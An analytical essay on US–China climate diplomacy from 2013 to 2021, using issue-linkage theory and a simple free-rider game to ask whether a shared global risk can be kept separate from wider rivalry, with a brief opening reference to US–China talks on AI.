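# US–China climate cooperation as a test of separating a shared global risk from rivalry

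## What it means to keep a shared risk separate from rivalry

The United States and China emit more greenhouse gases than any other two countries. Their governments have negotiated on climate change since 2013, while quarrelling over cyber theft, trade, human rights and Taiwan. Some of those quarrels didn't affect the climate talks, but Beijing broke the talks off in August 2022 over Taiwan, and a new administration in Washington dropped the subject in January 2025. This record is relevant to other dangers that rivals share, including artificial intelligence. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI and first met in May 2024.

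Compartmentalization is the practice of keeping cooperation on one issue going whatever happens in the rest of a relationship. Its opposite, issue linkage, makes cooperation on one issue depend on conduct in another. A government that compartmentalizes climate change might impose sanctions on Chinese firms one day and still expect to hold climate talks in Beijing the next. The Liberal Patriot, an American political magazine, described the Biden administration's version of the policy as "a sort of reverse or anti-linkage". Under compartmentalization, a government does not withhold climate cooperation as a punishment or make concessions on other issues to obtain it. According to *Avoiding the climate canard in US-China relations*, published by the Washington research institute Brookings, President Obama's climate negotiators never had authority to trade away other issues for Chinese help on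 climate.

### Tactical and substantive linkage

How far issues can be separated depends on what links them. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), a study of how governments come to cooperate on money, the oceans and technology transfer, the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished tactical from substantive linkage, terms that Kenneth Oye had discussed the year before. Linkage is tactical when a government ties otherwise unconnected issues together only for bargaining, holding back on one to extract something on the other. It is substantive when a policy on either issue affects the other. Haas mentioned a case from 1970s trade diplomacy, in which developing countries bundled many commodities into a single programme. Robert Rothstein, a scholar of those talks, thought the bundle essentially tactical because it was used to hold a varied bloc of countries together.

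Climate diplomacy offers examples of both tactical and substantive linkage. In 2021, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned that climate cooperation could not flourish apart from the wider relationship. A commentary in Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper, described this as tactical linkage, though without using the term, arguing that Beijing wanted concessions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and other disputes in return for progress on climate. The joint statement of February 2014, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014), shows substantive linkage, because the two governments paired climate change with air pollution from burning fossil fuels. Negotiators did not create that connection and cannot remove it, since a coal plant emits carbon dioxide and soot from the same chimney, and a government that closes the plant reduces both.

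Calling linkage "tactical" is a judgement about motive, which outsiders can rarely check. Asia Times presents the Chinese preference for linkage as a general view of diplomacy in which discussions in all areas are connected. An official who sincerely believes that no joint project survives deep mistrust is making a claim about cause and effect, which is closer to substantive linkage than to extortion, though the two look much the same from Washington.

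The distinction matters because governments can undo a tactical link by choice, whereas a substantive link remains even if they agree to ignore it. In *Learning to Learn*, Haas and Haas (1995) made a related point about whether a problem can be divided into parts. In the early decades of the United Nations, they wrote, diplomats kept security, trade balances, development aid and human rights in "almost watertight compartments". Later problems were harder to divide. Haas and Haas called a problem nondecomposable if an effective solution must account for all its links to other problems, and partially decomposable if a solution can leave some of those links aside. They argued that treating a problem as fully separable makes it easier to act, but that such action works less and less often where the links are real.

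Compartmentalization therefore depends on climate change being at least partly separable from the rivalry between the two countries. Some of the rivalry does seem separable. Who governs Taiwan, for example, has no direct effect on how much methane leaks from a Chinese coal mine. Trade is harder to separate, because an American tariff on Chinese solar panels also raises the cost of cutting American emissions. The Diplomat's *Protecting the Global Climate Agenda in an Era of China-US Competition* (2025) described a rivalry that had extended to the energy transition itself, with the two countries competing over the goods they would need to cut emissions.

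A request for separation can also be a bargaining move. According to *To Link or Not to Link?* (2014), a study of how agendas change during international negotiations, states add and remove issues to shift the outcome in their favour. A government that intends to keep up pressure on trade and human rights gains if the other side agrees not to withhold climate cooperation in response. The other side gives up leverage and may ask for something in return. The two governments can disagree about this even if both accept the science.

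### Why climate looked like the easiest case

If the two countries could keep any subject separate from their disputes, climate change seemed the most likely one. They agreed on the danger. They accepted the "overwhelming scientific consensus" and the worsening effects of warming in their February 2014 statement, and that November they called climate change one of the greatest threats facing humanity in the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014). Rising seas and failed harvests harm both countries, and neither gains a military advantage over the other from a more stable climate.

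Neither the United States nor China could solve climate change alone. In 2014 they together accounted for over a third of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the November announcement. If one had stopped emitting, the other could have gone on warming the planet for both. Even a perfect agreement between them would have left nearly two-thirds of emissions to other countries, but no agreement among those countries could have sufficed without them. The two have the "critical mass" for a solution, in the words of the Wilson Center's *Climate Superpowers?*, and it is difficult to see one if they fail to cooperate. Commentators sometimes give a higher share, such as the figure of over 40 percent in The Japan Times (2021), but that figure covers only carbon dioxide.

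The same Japan Times commentary concluded that if the United States and China cannot work together on climate, they cannot work together anywhere. That follows only if climate is the easiest case, and in one respect it is not. Haas argued in the 1960s that an international body's ability to solve problems depended partly on whether its task was separable from core questions of national power and status, as Ruggie et al. (2005) recount in a survey of his work. Climate policy is hard to separate from those questions. Emissions come from power stations, steelworks and vehicles, the industry on which a great power's strength rests, so a promise to cut them is a promise about how that industry will grow. Although the shared harm made climate an easy case, the changes each side had to make to prevent that harm made it a fairly hard one. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cautioned in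 a study of climate finance against taking for granted the willingness to separate the issue from wider tensions.

### The free-rider problem

Parties can all want an outcome without each having an interest in contributing to it. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it arises when a benefit reaches even those who contributed nothing. A stable climate is such a benefit because no one can confine it to the countries that cut their emissions.

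Suppose two countries, A and B, can each cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 10 and benefits each country by 6. If both cut, each gains 2. If only one cuts, it loses 4 and the other gains 6. If neither cuts, both get 0.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A +2, B +2 | A −4, B +6 |
| **A does not cut** | A +6, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

Both countries do better if both cut emissions than if neither does. But whatever B decides, A gains 4 by not cutting: it gets 6 rather than 2 if B cuts, and 0 rather than −4 if B does not. The same is true for B. Each therefore prefers that the other pay for cuts, and if neither cuts, both end at 0. This problem arises whenever a cut costs a country more than that country gains from it but less than the two gain together. Even close friends would face it, but rivals have another reason to care who pays, because money one spends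 on cutting emissions can't go toward competing with the other.

Both countries may keep cutting emissions if they face the choice every year and each threatens to stop for good as soon as the other stops. A country that cheats then gains 6 once and nothing afterwards, while a country that keeps cutting gains 2 every year. The threat works if governments value a gain next year at least two-thirds as much as the same gain this year. Governments that face elections or slow growth may not be that patient.

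Climate cooperation can be easier to sustain when it is linked to a benefit that a country can be denied. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, review two such proposals. Scott Barrett proposed linking environmental protection to trade liberalization, so that the threat of trade sanctions deters free riders. Others proposed linking it to research and development, so that a country that does not help with the environment loses the benefits of technological cooperation. In the example above, let trade between A and B be worth 5 a year to each, and let each threaten to end both the trade and its own cuts if the other cheats. Each country now gets 7 every year if it keeps its word, or 11 once if it cheats. The threat works even if governments value next year's gain at only about 36 percent of this year's.

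The main theoretical argument against compartmentalization is that a government that promises never to link climate to other issues gives up its best means of enforcing a climate bargain. The same model also supports the opposing argument. *Linkage Politics*, an article that extends the repeated game to punishments across several issues, shows that a defection in one game can bring down cooperation in another. If A and B have a trade dispute unrelated to emissions, a linked climate bargain collapses too. Linkage therefore suits countries that expect to keep most of their bargains. The United States and China expected to quarrel, and they had already begun to restrict each other's trade and technology on other grounds, so each had less left to withhold for the sake of the climate. This makes the case for separation stronger for them, though separation does not solve the free-rider problem.

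The main forum for negotiating on climate change is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty whose members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). At the 2015 conference they adopted the Paris Agreement, which the United States and China joined together in September 2016, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2016). Under the agreement, each country sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. A country that misses its target faces no penalty. The agreement gained nearly universal membership by leaving the incentive to free-ride largely intact, and it relies on countries to encourage or embarrass one another into doing more. Talks between the United States and China, the two largest emitters, were one place where that could happen.

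### Three measures of cooperation

People who say that climate cooperation between the two countries "worked" or "failed" may be judging different things, such as whether officials kept meeting, whether the meetings produced anything, or whether either country acted on its emissions.

The bilateral channel is the regular official talks between the two governments on one subject. It is open if officials with authority to negotiate meet at roughly the expected times. This is the most direct test of compartmentalization, because compartmentalization means keeping cooperation on one subject going through a crisis elsewhere. It is also the easiest test to pass without making progress, because two delegations can meet for years and settle nothing.

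A deliverable is a text, target or mechanism that a meeting produces and announces. A new target with a date matters more than a working group, which matters more than a reaffirmation of an earlier statement. Governments often wait for a summit to announce what they had already decided at home, so a long list of deliverables may contain little that the talks brought about.

National action is what each country does at home about the risk, with or without an agreement: its laws, its subsidies, the plants it builds and closes, and the resulting emissions. It is the only measure that affects the climate, and the one that diplomacy influences least. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *Why US-China Rivalry Can Actually Help Fight Climate Change* argues that powerful domestic groups do more to determine climate policy than the state of US–China cooperation does. Its examples include manufacturers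 in Guangdong who want to export electric cars and Texas executives who grow rich on wind turbines. A fall in emissions during a period of talks is therefore poor evidence that the talks caused it. Better evidence would be a policy that a government had resisted before a joint commitment and adopted soon after it.

The measures can diverge so far that a diplomat and an atmospheric scientist would rank the same two years in opposite order. In an invented case, countries A and B hold climate talks twice a year. In March, A's navy seizes a fishing boat, and B calls off the talks. The two countries hold no meetings and issue no joint statements for the rest of the year. But B's provinces keep building wind farms, because the turbine makers employ many people there, and A's fuel standards for cars remain in force. Emissions fall by 2 percent in both countries. The next year, A returns the boat,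 the talks resume, and the delegations publish a twenty-paragraph joint statement with a shared goal for methane. That autumn, a new majority in A's parliament repeals the fuel standards, and A's emissions rise.

### Suspension and lapse

A bilateral channel can close through suspension or lapse, which have largely separate causes. In a suspension, one government declares a halt in response to a dispute. B suspended the talks after the seizure of the boat. It named a grievance, and everyone understood that the talks might resume if A dealt with it. In a lapse, the channel ends because one government no longer wants its subject pursued. If A elects a president who thinks climate policy is a waste of money, officials may stop scheduling the talks without any announcement or grievance, even if relations between the two countries are excellent.

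Writers often use one word for both the suspension and the lapse of climate cooperation, as when The Diplomat wrote of its "collapse". The two are very different evidence about whether a shared risk can be kept separate from rivalry. A suspension is direct evidence against it, since a dispute over another issue has stopped climate work. A lapse is weak evidence either way, because a government that does not want climate cooperation has no reason to continue it, even if the issue is kept fully separate from rivalry.

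Suspensions and lapses also have different remedies. Diplomats can end a suspension by settling the dispute, waiting until it cools, or offering a concession that lets the other side return without embarrassment. These steps don't help with a lapse, which ends when a government changes its mind about the subject or when voters or a ruling party change the government. A suspension can also turn into a lapse. If B has suspended the talks over the boat, and A's new president takes office before the two sides settle the matter, B may get its boat back after A has stopped sending negotiators.

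## 2013 to 2020: the Obama–Xi announcement and the first US withdrawal

In the two decades before 2013, the United States and China usually opposed each other in climate negotiations, mainly over which countries had to act. The UNFCCC sorted its members into developed and developing countries, with China in the second group. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first climate treaty with binding limits on emissions, set those limits only for developed countries. Yu Xiaodong explains in the podcast *Climate of Trust* that Beijing thought this fair because rich countries had caused the problem while industrializing and had profited from it.

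Todd Stern, who was President Obama's climate envoy, recalled in an interview that months before Kyoto, the Senate had passed a resolution opposing any treaty that would hurt the American economy or leave developing countries out (Georgetown University, *Todd Stern*, 2019). President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto process soon after taking office in 2001.

### From Copenhagen to the working group

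The two positions clashed at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, where governments had hoped to finish a new treaty. Developing countries refused to accept legally binding targets, and the United States would not accept them unless China did. Denmark, the host, proposed that countries begin with political commitments, but its draft leaked, and developing countries mostly stayed away from the small meetings the Danes tried to arrange. On the last day Obama, looking for China's premier, Wen Jiabao, walked unannounced into Wen's meeting with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. According to Stern, they settled two points that China had resisted within about an hour. Countries would submit their targets to the UN instead of only announcing them at home, and developing countries' reports on their emissions would be open to "international consultations and analysis". The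 full conference then took note of the resulting Copenhagen Accord but declined to adopt it.

The Copenhagen conference failed to produce a treaty, but it left a basis for later cooperation. Just before the meeting, the United States offered to cut its emissions to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020, and China offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45 percent over the same period. Yu describes the Copenhagen Accord as the first common framework for reducing emissions in which both countries took part.

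Climate change remained a minor subject between the two governments for some years. In May 2012 it got little more than a mention near the end of a long list at their annual cabinet-level meeting, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, according to NRDC's *How the U.S. and China are Reinvigorating the Battle Against Climate Change*. That changed when John Kerry became secretary of state in early 2013 and pressed for more. On April 13 the two governments set up a Climate Change Working Group under Stern and Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's powerful planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. The group was to report to the annual dialogue, which gave officials a yearly deadline for producing something new.

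In the *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (2013), which the state-run China Daily printed in full, the two governments wrote that climate cooperation could "serve as a pillar of the bilateral relationship" and build trust between them. Stern had been making that argument to Xie since March 2009. He thought two countries at odds over the South China Sea, human rights, currency and intellectual property needed one subject on which they visibly got along.

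The pillar argument fits awkwardly with compartmentalization. A government that values climate talks for their effect on the wider relationship has a reason to protect them when relations are poor, but it may also come to see them as a favour to the other side that it can withdraw.

The first agreement came in June 2013, when Obama met China's new president, Xi Jinping, at the Sunnylands estate in California. They agreed to work together to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers had adopted HFCs to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but many HFCs are potent greenhouse gases. Without limits, HFC emissions could have grown to nearly 20 percent of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, according to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013). A global phase-down could avoid the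 equivalent of some 90 billion tons of carbon dioxide by that year, or about two years of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at the time.

The two presidents agreed to reduce HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, while continuing to count the emissions under the UNFCCC. This avoided much of the old quarrel because every country belonged to the Montreal Protocol, and developing countries had obligations under it similar to those of rich ones, though they started ten years later and could get help with the cost from a fund. Stern called the HFC agreement the biggest deliverable of the Sunnylands meeting. In September, according to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*, the presidents agreed to set up a group under the protocol to discuss an amendment. The protocol's members adopted such an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October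 2016.

### Nine months of secret talks

In January 2014 Kerry asked Stern what they should do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two countries jointly announce the targets they would bring to the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would agree, because it might lose support among developing countries by making a joint announcement with the United States.

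The journalist Jeff Goodell's *How a deal was sealed* reconstructs the talks that followed, largely from interviews with the American side. In his account, Stern telephoned Xie in February, and Kerry raised the idea with Xi in Beijing a few days later. The Chinese found it interesting but were in no hurry. Obama wrote to Xi in March, in a letter that also covered North Korea and the South China Sea. In June his Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, rules to cut carbon emissions from power plants by 30 percent by 2030. Congress had rejected climate legislation in 2010, so these rules were the main evidence that the United States could keep a promise. In July Chinese officials told Stern and John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser, that a deal might be possible, though not before 2015.

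Obama wrote again in September, this time mainly about climate. Later that month Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli met him in New York and told him that Xi had decided to go ahead and wanted to announce the deal in November, when Beijing was to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

The Chinese proposed specific figures only in the last week of October, when they offered to stop the growth of carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but the Chinese replied that the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, had already cleared 2030. The Americans then looked for something to make the offer more credible at home. They learned that China had an internal goal of drawing 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030, and pressed the Chinese to include it. The Chinese hesitated to make the goal public. They also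 wanted language on the different duties of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept.

Obama flew to Beijing without a deal. The day before the summit, China agreed to publish the 20 percent goal and say it would try to peak its emissions earlier, in exchange for keeping a distinction between developed and developing countries in the text. Nothing had leaked in nine months, and the announcement on November 12 astonished the journalists in the room.

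### The terms

The announcement contained one target for the United States and two for China, as the text published by the White House shows.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Gases covered** | Greenhouse gases, economy-wide | Carbon dioxide |
| **Emissions target** | 26–28% below the 2005 level in 2025 | A peak around 2030 |
| **Energy target** | None | Around 20% of primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 |
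| **"Best efforts"** | To reach 28% | To peak early |

The governments stated every target with the verb "intends", which describes a plan but creates no duty to carry it out. The phrase "best efforts" applied only to the harder end of each emissions target. The full text, which the Danish parliament also published, contained no penalties for failure, no inspections and no interim targets that might have shown early that a country was falling behind. *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China*, a brief for the US Congress by Lawrence, Leggett and Morrison (2014), called the targets voluntary.

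The American target also set a level of emissions for a given year, whereas the Chinese target set only a date for emissions to peak, so China could meet it with a low peak or a very high one. Stern defended this difference in general terms, arguing that a mature economy can cut its total emissions, while one growing at 9 or 10 percent a year can at first only emit less than it otherwise would have. Still, an outsider in 2014 could not have calculated from the text how much carbon dioxide China would emit in 2030.

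On paper, both promises required substantial work. According to the White House fact sheet *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the American goal meant roughly doubling the pace of emissions cuts, from 1.2 percent a year between 2005 and 2020 to between 2.3 and 2.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. The Chinese energy goal meant building 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030, more than the capacity of all China's coal-fired plants at the time.

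### Did it make the Paris Agreement possible?

In an interview quoted in *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern called the announcement the most important single event on the way to Paris. A host at Brookings (2015), introducing Stern days after the Paris conference, said the deal had "transformed the global landscape", and Mother Jones (2017) called China's promise to peak its emissions the "secret sauce" of the Paris Agreement. Most of this praise comes from people who took part in the talks or admired them, so it matters less than how the announcement might have helped.

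One such step was to weaken the division between rich and developing countries that had wrecked the Copenhagen talks. China led the developing countries' side, so once it had announced an emissions target alongside the United States, India, Brazil and others found it harder to claim that only rich countries should make such promises. Jairam Ramesh, a long-time Indian negotiator, told Goodell that the deal "raises the bar for other nations".

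The wording of the November announcement also helped. Since 1992 negotiators had used the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" to mean that rich countries had greater obligations. The announcement kept the phrase and added "in light of different national circumstances". Circumstances change as a country grows richer, so the addition made the old lists of developed and developing countries less important without abolishing them. The Paris Agreement uses almost the same words.

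The two governments continued to settle disputes that might otherwise have derailed the Paris conference. In September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they issued the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). It supported a stronger system for reporting and reviewing each country's actions, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. Their leaders had argued over much the same question on the final afternoon at Copenhagen. The two governments also agreed that countries should raise their ambition over time and publish mid-century strategies.

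The 2015 statement listed more national measures than the 2014 one. China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 60–65 percent from the 2005 level by 2030, to start a national emissions trading system in 2017, and to provide 20 billion yuan for climate action in other developing countries. The United States cited the final Clean Power Plan and reaffirmed a pledge of $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries.

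The Paris conference was still difficult, and Stern remembered that the Americans were wrestling with the Chinese two days before it ended. But by then both presidents had staked their reputations on an agreement, and their negotiators knew each other very well. Stern had taken Xie to a Chicago Cubs game, and Xie had shown Stern around Xie's home town. Climate Home News reported that many people credited the two men's friendship with delivering the treaty.

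The two countries also helped the agreement take effect quickly. It needed at least 55 members that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's emissions. The United States and China, which produced well over a third of those emissions, formally joined together in September 2016 under Obama and Xi. The agreement entered into force on November 4, 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the American presidential election.

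It is easier to show that the 2014 announcement helped than that it made all this possible. Paris rested on targets that countries chose for themselves, a method the Copenhagen Accord had used six years earlier. UNFCCC's *World's Two Biggest Economies Give Important Boost towards New Global Climate Agreement* noted that the European Union had announced its own target of at least 40 percent in October 2014. Perhaps Stern and Xie could have reached the same compromises in 2015 without a presidential ceremony. Still, it seems nearly certain that an agreement needed some understanding between Washington and Beijing. The United States would not have accepted another treaty like Kyoto, and a treaty without China would have left out the largest emitter. The November announcement established that understanding a year before Paris, which gave other governments time to plan around it.

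### Did China promise only what it would have done anyway?

Republicans in Washington immediately attacked the deal. PolitiFact quoted Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, as complaining that it required the Chinese "to do nothing at all for 16 years". The columnist Charles Krauthammer thought it was the most one-sided deal since the sale of Manhattan.

McConnell's version was wrong about the work involved. A country's emissions can't level off in 2030 unless it has spent years building alternatives to coal plants, and The Conversation (2014) pointed out that the 20 percent goal meant doubling the non-fossil share from about 10 percent. It also acknowledged that China had already started on this. A more careful criticism would have been that China was going to do the work with or without Obama, and several facts support it.

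According to the White House's fact sheet, American officials expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of economic reforms, plans to reduce air pollution and energy policies it had already adopted. The 20 percent goal had existed inside the Chinese government before the Americans heard of it. The Americans asked for an earlier peak but did not get one. Judged by whether a government adopts a policy it had previously resisted, the negotiations changed China's plans rather little. They made an internal goal public and added a promise to try to peak early.

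China had strong reasons of its own to burn less coal. One study that Goodell cites found that air pollution contributed to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010, and the American ambassador, Max Baucus, thought the government might face a revolt if it did nothing. If cleaner air in Beijing and Shanghai was reason enough to cut coal use, China had no reason to free-ride and needed no bargain to make those cuts.

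The same criticism largely applies to the United States. According to IISD's *The United States and China's New Climate Change Commitments* (2014), Kerry said that both countries had based their targets on analysis of what existing policy could achieve. Obama's team had chosen a figure that he could try to reach without Congress. So each government mostly announced what it already hoped to do. That is a weak answer to the free-rider problem, because neither side made a sacrifice in return for the other's.

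The announcement was more useful as information. Before November 2014, a government in Delhi or Brasília could reasonably suspect that the two largest emitters would do nothing and blame each other. American opponents of climate policy had long used Chinese inaction as a reason to wait. A public target made both positions harder to hold, even if the plan behind it was old. The critics were largely right that the deal changed China's policy very little, but they were wrong to conclude that it was worthless, because its main effect was on other countries and on the climate debate inside the United States.

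### The hacking indictment as a test

On May 19, 2014, three months into the secret talks, the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking into American organizations to steal commercial secrets. The alleged victims included Westinghouse, US Steel, the steelworkers' union and the solar panel maker SolarWorld, according to DW's *China summons US ambassador*. The United States had never before prosecuted known state actors for cyber-espionage.

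China denied the charges and retaliated the same day. It suspended the US–China Cyber Working Group, citing a "lack of sincerity" in Washington, according to the foreign ministry statement in *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (China Daily, 2014). The group was about a year old, and Washington had considered it a diplomatic success. It was still suspended at the end of June. *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (Pennington, 2014) reported that American officials wanted to restart it and would raise the matter at the July dialogue, where climate cooperation was also on the agenda.

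Climate cooperation continued, including the secret talks on targets. In June 2014, American and Chinese officials met in Beijing for a workshop on enforcing emission rules for heavy trucks and for their annual forum on energy efficiency. On July 8 they discussed domestic climate policy and announced four joint projects to capture carbon dioxide from industrial sources and store or use it. The U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2014) listed these in its report that month, along with new work on forests and industrial boilers.

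This is evidence for compartmentalization. Both groups came out of the same effort to improve relations in 2013, but Beijing closed one and kept the climate group working. If the Chinese government had always treated the relationship as a single whole, the climate group would have been an obvious one to close too.

The dispute was a fairly mild test, however. China kept its retaliation to cyber issues, which is the ordinary way to avoid a wider quarrel. The officers were in little danger, since there was no sign that Beijing would consider extraditing them. The dispute also did not concern Taiwan, over which Beijing broke off climate talks in 2022. Taiwan caused relatively little trouble in 2014. The White House's *Remarks by President Obama and President Xi Jinping in Joint Press Conference* records Obama restating the established American policy on it during his November visit.

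The United States and China had many other disputes in 2014. The United States accused China of coercing Japan and the Philippines over disputed waters, and China launched a development bank outside the American-led financial system. Pro-democracy protesters were on the streets of Hong Kong, and Chinese newspapers suggested that Washington was behind them. At the press conference where the two presidents presented their climate targets, Obama raised human rights, Tibet and stolen trade secrets, and an American reporter asked Xi about correspondents who could not get residency permits.

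But the two governments presented the targets alongside other agreements from the same visit, on military notifications, encounters at sea, longer visas and tariffs on technology products. The Rolling Stone version of Goodell's account, *The Secret Deal to Save the Planet*, adds that American diplomats had sensed from the start that China was looking for common ground to improve relations. The two governments thus kept climate apart from their disputes but linked it to other areas of cooperation. This was easier than full separation, because neither had to cooperate on climate at a time when it wanted nothing else from the other.

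Both presidents also had personal reasons to protect the deal. Xi was hosting APEC and wanted a large result. Fox News (2014) reported that he repeatedly told Obama that China expected to be treated as an equal. A joint announcement publicly put the two countries on the same footing. Climate seems to have mattered less to the Chinese audience. According to a survey of the coverage by the law-firm blog Inside Energy & Environment, the party newspaper People's Daily led with the presidents' meeting and put the emissions targets on page 2. The blog concluded that the deal mattered in China mainly as a sign of national stature.

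Obama's party had just lost the midterm elections, and Congress would pass no climate law. A deal with Beijing gave him an achievement that needed no vote, more influence over the Paris talks, and an answer to opponents who said China was doing nothing. Both leaders had so much to lose that neither needed a principle of separating climate from other disputes to continue the talks that summer. The 2014 record cannot show whether the talks would have survived a dispute that mattered more to one of them than the deal.

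### The lapse of 2017 to 2020

Within weeks of the announcement, David Victor, a political scientist in San Diego, identified its weak point, telling Goodell it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". Podesta expected the Standing Committee's approval to bind China, but the American target depended on regulations that a court or a new president could undo. The Supreme Court blocked the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, before it had taken effect, and the Trump administration later repealed it.

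Trump announced on June 1, 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. One of his complaints was that China could go on increasing its emissions for 13 years, an updated version of McConnell's objection. Mother Jones replied that his view of China was outdated because its emissions might already have peaked in 2014. But Chinese emissions later rose well above their 2014 level.

A member could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force, and then had to wait another year. By joining early enough to bring the agreement into force in 2016, Obama and Xi had ensured that no successor could leave this way before November 2020. The United States formally left on November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost to Joe Biden.

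Climate cooperation lapsed in these years without any Chinese action provoking it, and Washington named no grievance that Beijing could have addressed to restore it. The timing supports this reading, since Trump announced the withdrawal two months after a cordial first meeting with Xi in Florida and the year before he began imposing large tariffs on Chinese goods. Rivalry did play a part in his reasoning. He described the Paris Agreement as a way for other countries to gain an economic advantage over the United States, a long-standing difficulty because promises about emissions are also promises about industry. But he objected to the climate bargain itself, so better Chinese behaviour on cyber theft or in the South China Sea would not have changed his mind.

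Some joint programmes depended more than others on political attention. The Climate Change Working Group, which Stern and Xie set up in 2013, had reported each year to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced that dialogue with four new ones on diplomacy and security, economics, law enforcement, and social and cultural matters, none of which was devoted to climate. The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Understanding the U.S.-China Climate Declaration* describes how the two governments had to create a similar working group in 2021 to restart technical cooperation.

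The Clean Energy Research Center had firmer support. Established in 2009, it brought together companies and research institutes from both countries and involved more than 1,000 researchers. The 2014 package had extended its mandate through 2020, with work on buildings, vehicles, coal technology, and energy and water. It could therefore formally continue through nearly all of Trump's term without a new decision by either president. Laboratories with a fixed term and money already promised are less exposed to an election than a committee that needs senior officials to convene it. They also have much less of the influence over national targets that was lost in the lapse.

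China made its strongest climate pledge of the decade during this lapse. On September 22, 2020, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China would aim to become carbon neutral before 2060, removing or offsetting as much carbon dioxide as it emitted. He also moved the target date for peak emissions from "around 2030" to "before 2030". The US government made no matching promise and left the Paris Agreement six weeks later.

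The pledge strengthens the critics' case about 2014, since China promised more without a US deal than it had with one. China expects to sell much of the world's solar panels and batteries, so it has reasons to plan for an economy without coal whoever is US president. But a promise for 2060 required little of China in 2020, and it was no more enforceable than the earlier targets. Xi may also have been responding to European leaders, who had been urging him to do more, or anticipating a US election that might soon bring the negotiators back. The bilateral channel was evidently not necessary for a large Chinese promise, but the sequence of events does not show whether Xi would have made it without the years of talks before Paris.

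## 2021: Kerry asks for separation and Wang Yi refuses

Joe Biden took office on January 20, 2021 and soon returned the United States to the Paris Agreement. He appointed John Kerry as his special envoy for climate, and Xie Zhenhua came back as China's negotiator. Both men had worked on the Paris Agreement, but relations between their governments were now far worse than in 2014. Time noted that Biden's officials stood by the Trump administration's finding of genocide in Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where Beijing had detained large numbers of the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority. Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary, had called China "the most significant threat" to the United States.

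### Kerry's position

At a White House briefing on January 27, Kerry said disputes with China over intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea would "never be traded for anything that has to do with climate". He called climate "a critical standalone issue" (TerraDaily, *US will work with China on climate despite other differences*).

Kerry promised Americans that the United States would not go easier on China's conduct on other issues in order to get a climate deal. Washington could keep that promise by itself, but Kerry also needed Beijing to agree to keep cooperating on climate whatever the United States did about that conduct. According to the Asia Society, he also insisted that China do more to cut emissions within the decade. He was therefore asking Beijing for two things and had ruled out concessions on other issues in return for either.

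Beijing rejected Kerry's request the next day. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China was ready to cooperate on climate, but that such cooperation was unlike "flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021* (2021) also records his warning against expecting Chinese support while interfering in China's domestic affairs. In April the foreign minister, Wang Yi, specified Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, saying the United States could not keep challenging China over them and still expect help on the issues Washington cared about, according to Rawabet Center's *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?*.

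American officials continued to treat separation as possible. Kerry's senior adviser, Jonathan Pershing, told US lawmakers in July that the climate talks had so far avoided sensitive topics such as forced labour in the solar industry. He said climate and human rights abuses were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out", according to CNN's *The US and China can't get along*.

### The April statement

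For a few months events fitted Pershing's view. In mid-April Kerry met Xie in Shanghai, becoming the first official of the Biden administration to visit China, according to DW's *US, China commit to climate cooperation* (2021). In the U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-China Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021), released on April 17, both countries said they intended to write long-term strategies for reaching net-zero emissions or carbon neutrality before COP26, the November climate conference in Glasgow. They would also encourage investment in cleaner energy in developing countries and phase down HFCs under the Kigali amendment. The statement listed eight areas for further discussion, including industry, farming, methane and aviation.

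The statement set no new emissions target, but it used the term "climate crisis", which the Asia Society said had not appeared in any official Chinese pronouncement before. In The Diplomat's *Li Shuo on China-US Climate Diplomacy* (2021), Li Shuo, a climate policy adviser at Greenpeace, said it was the first bilateral statement that did not cite "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle under which rich countries have greater obligations. He counted this omission as an American win, but the phrase returned in the joint declaration that the two governments issued at Glasgow.

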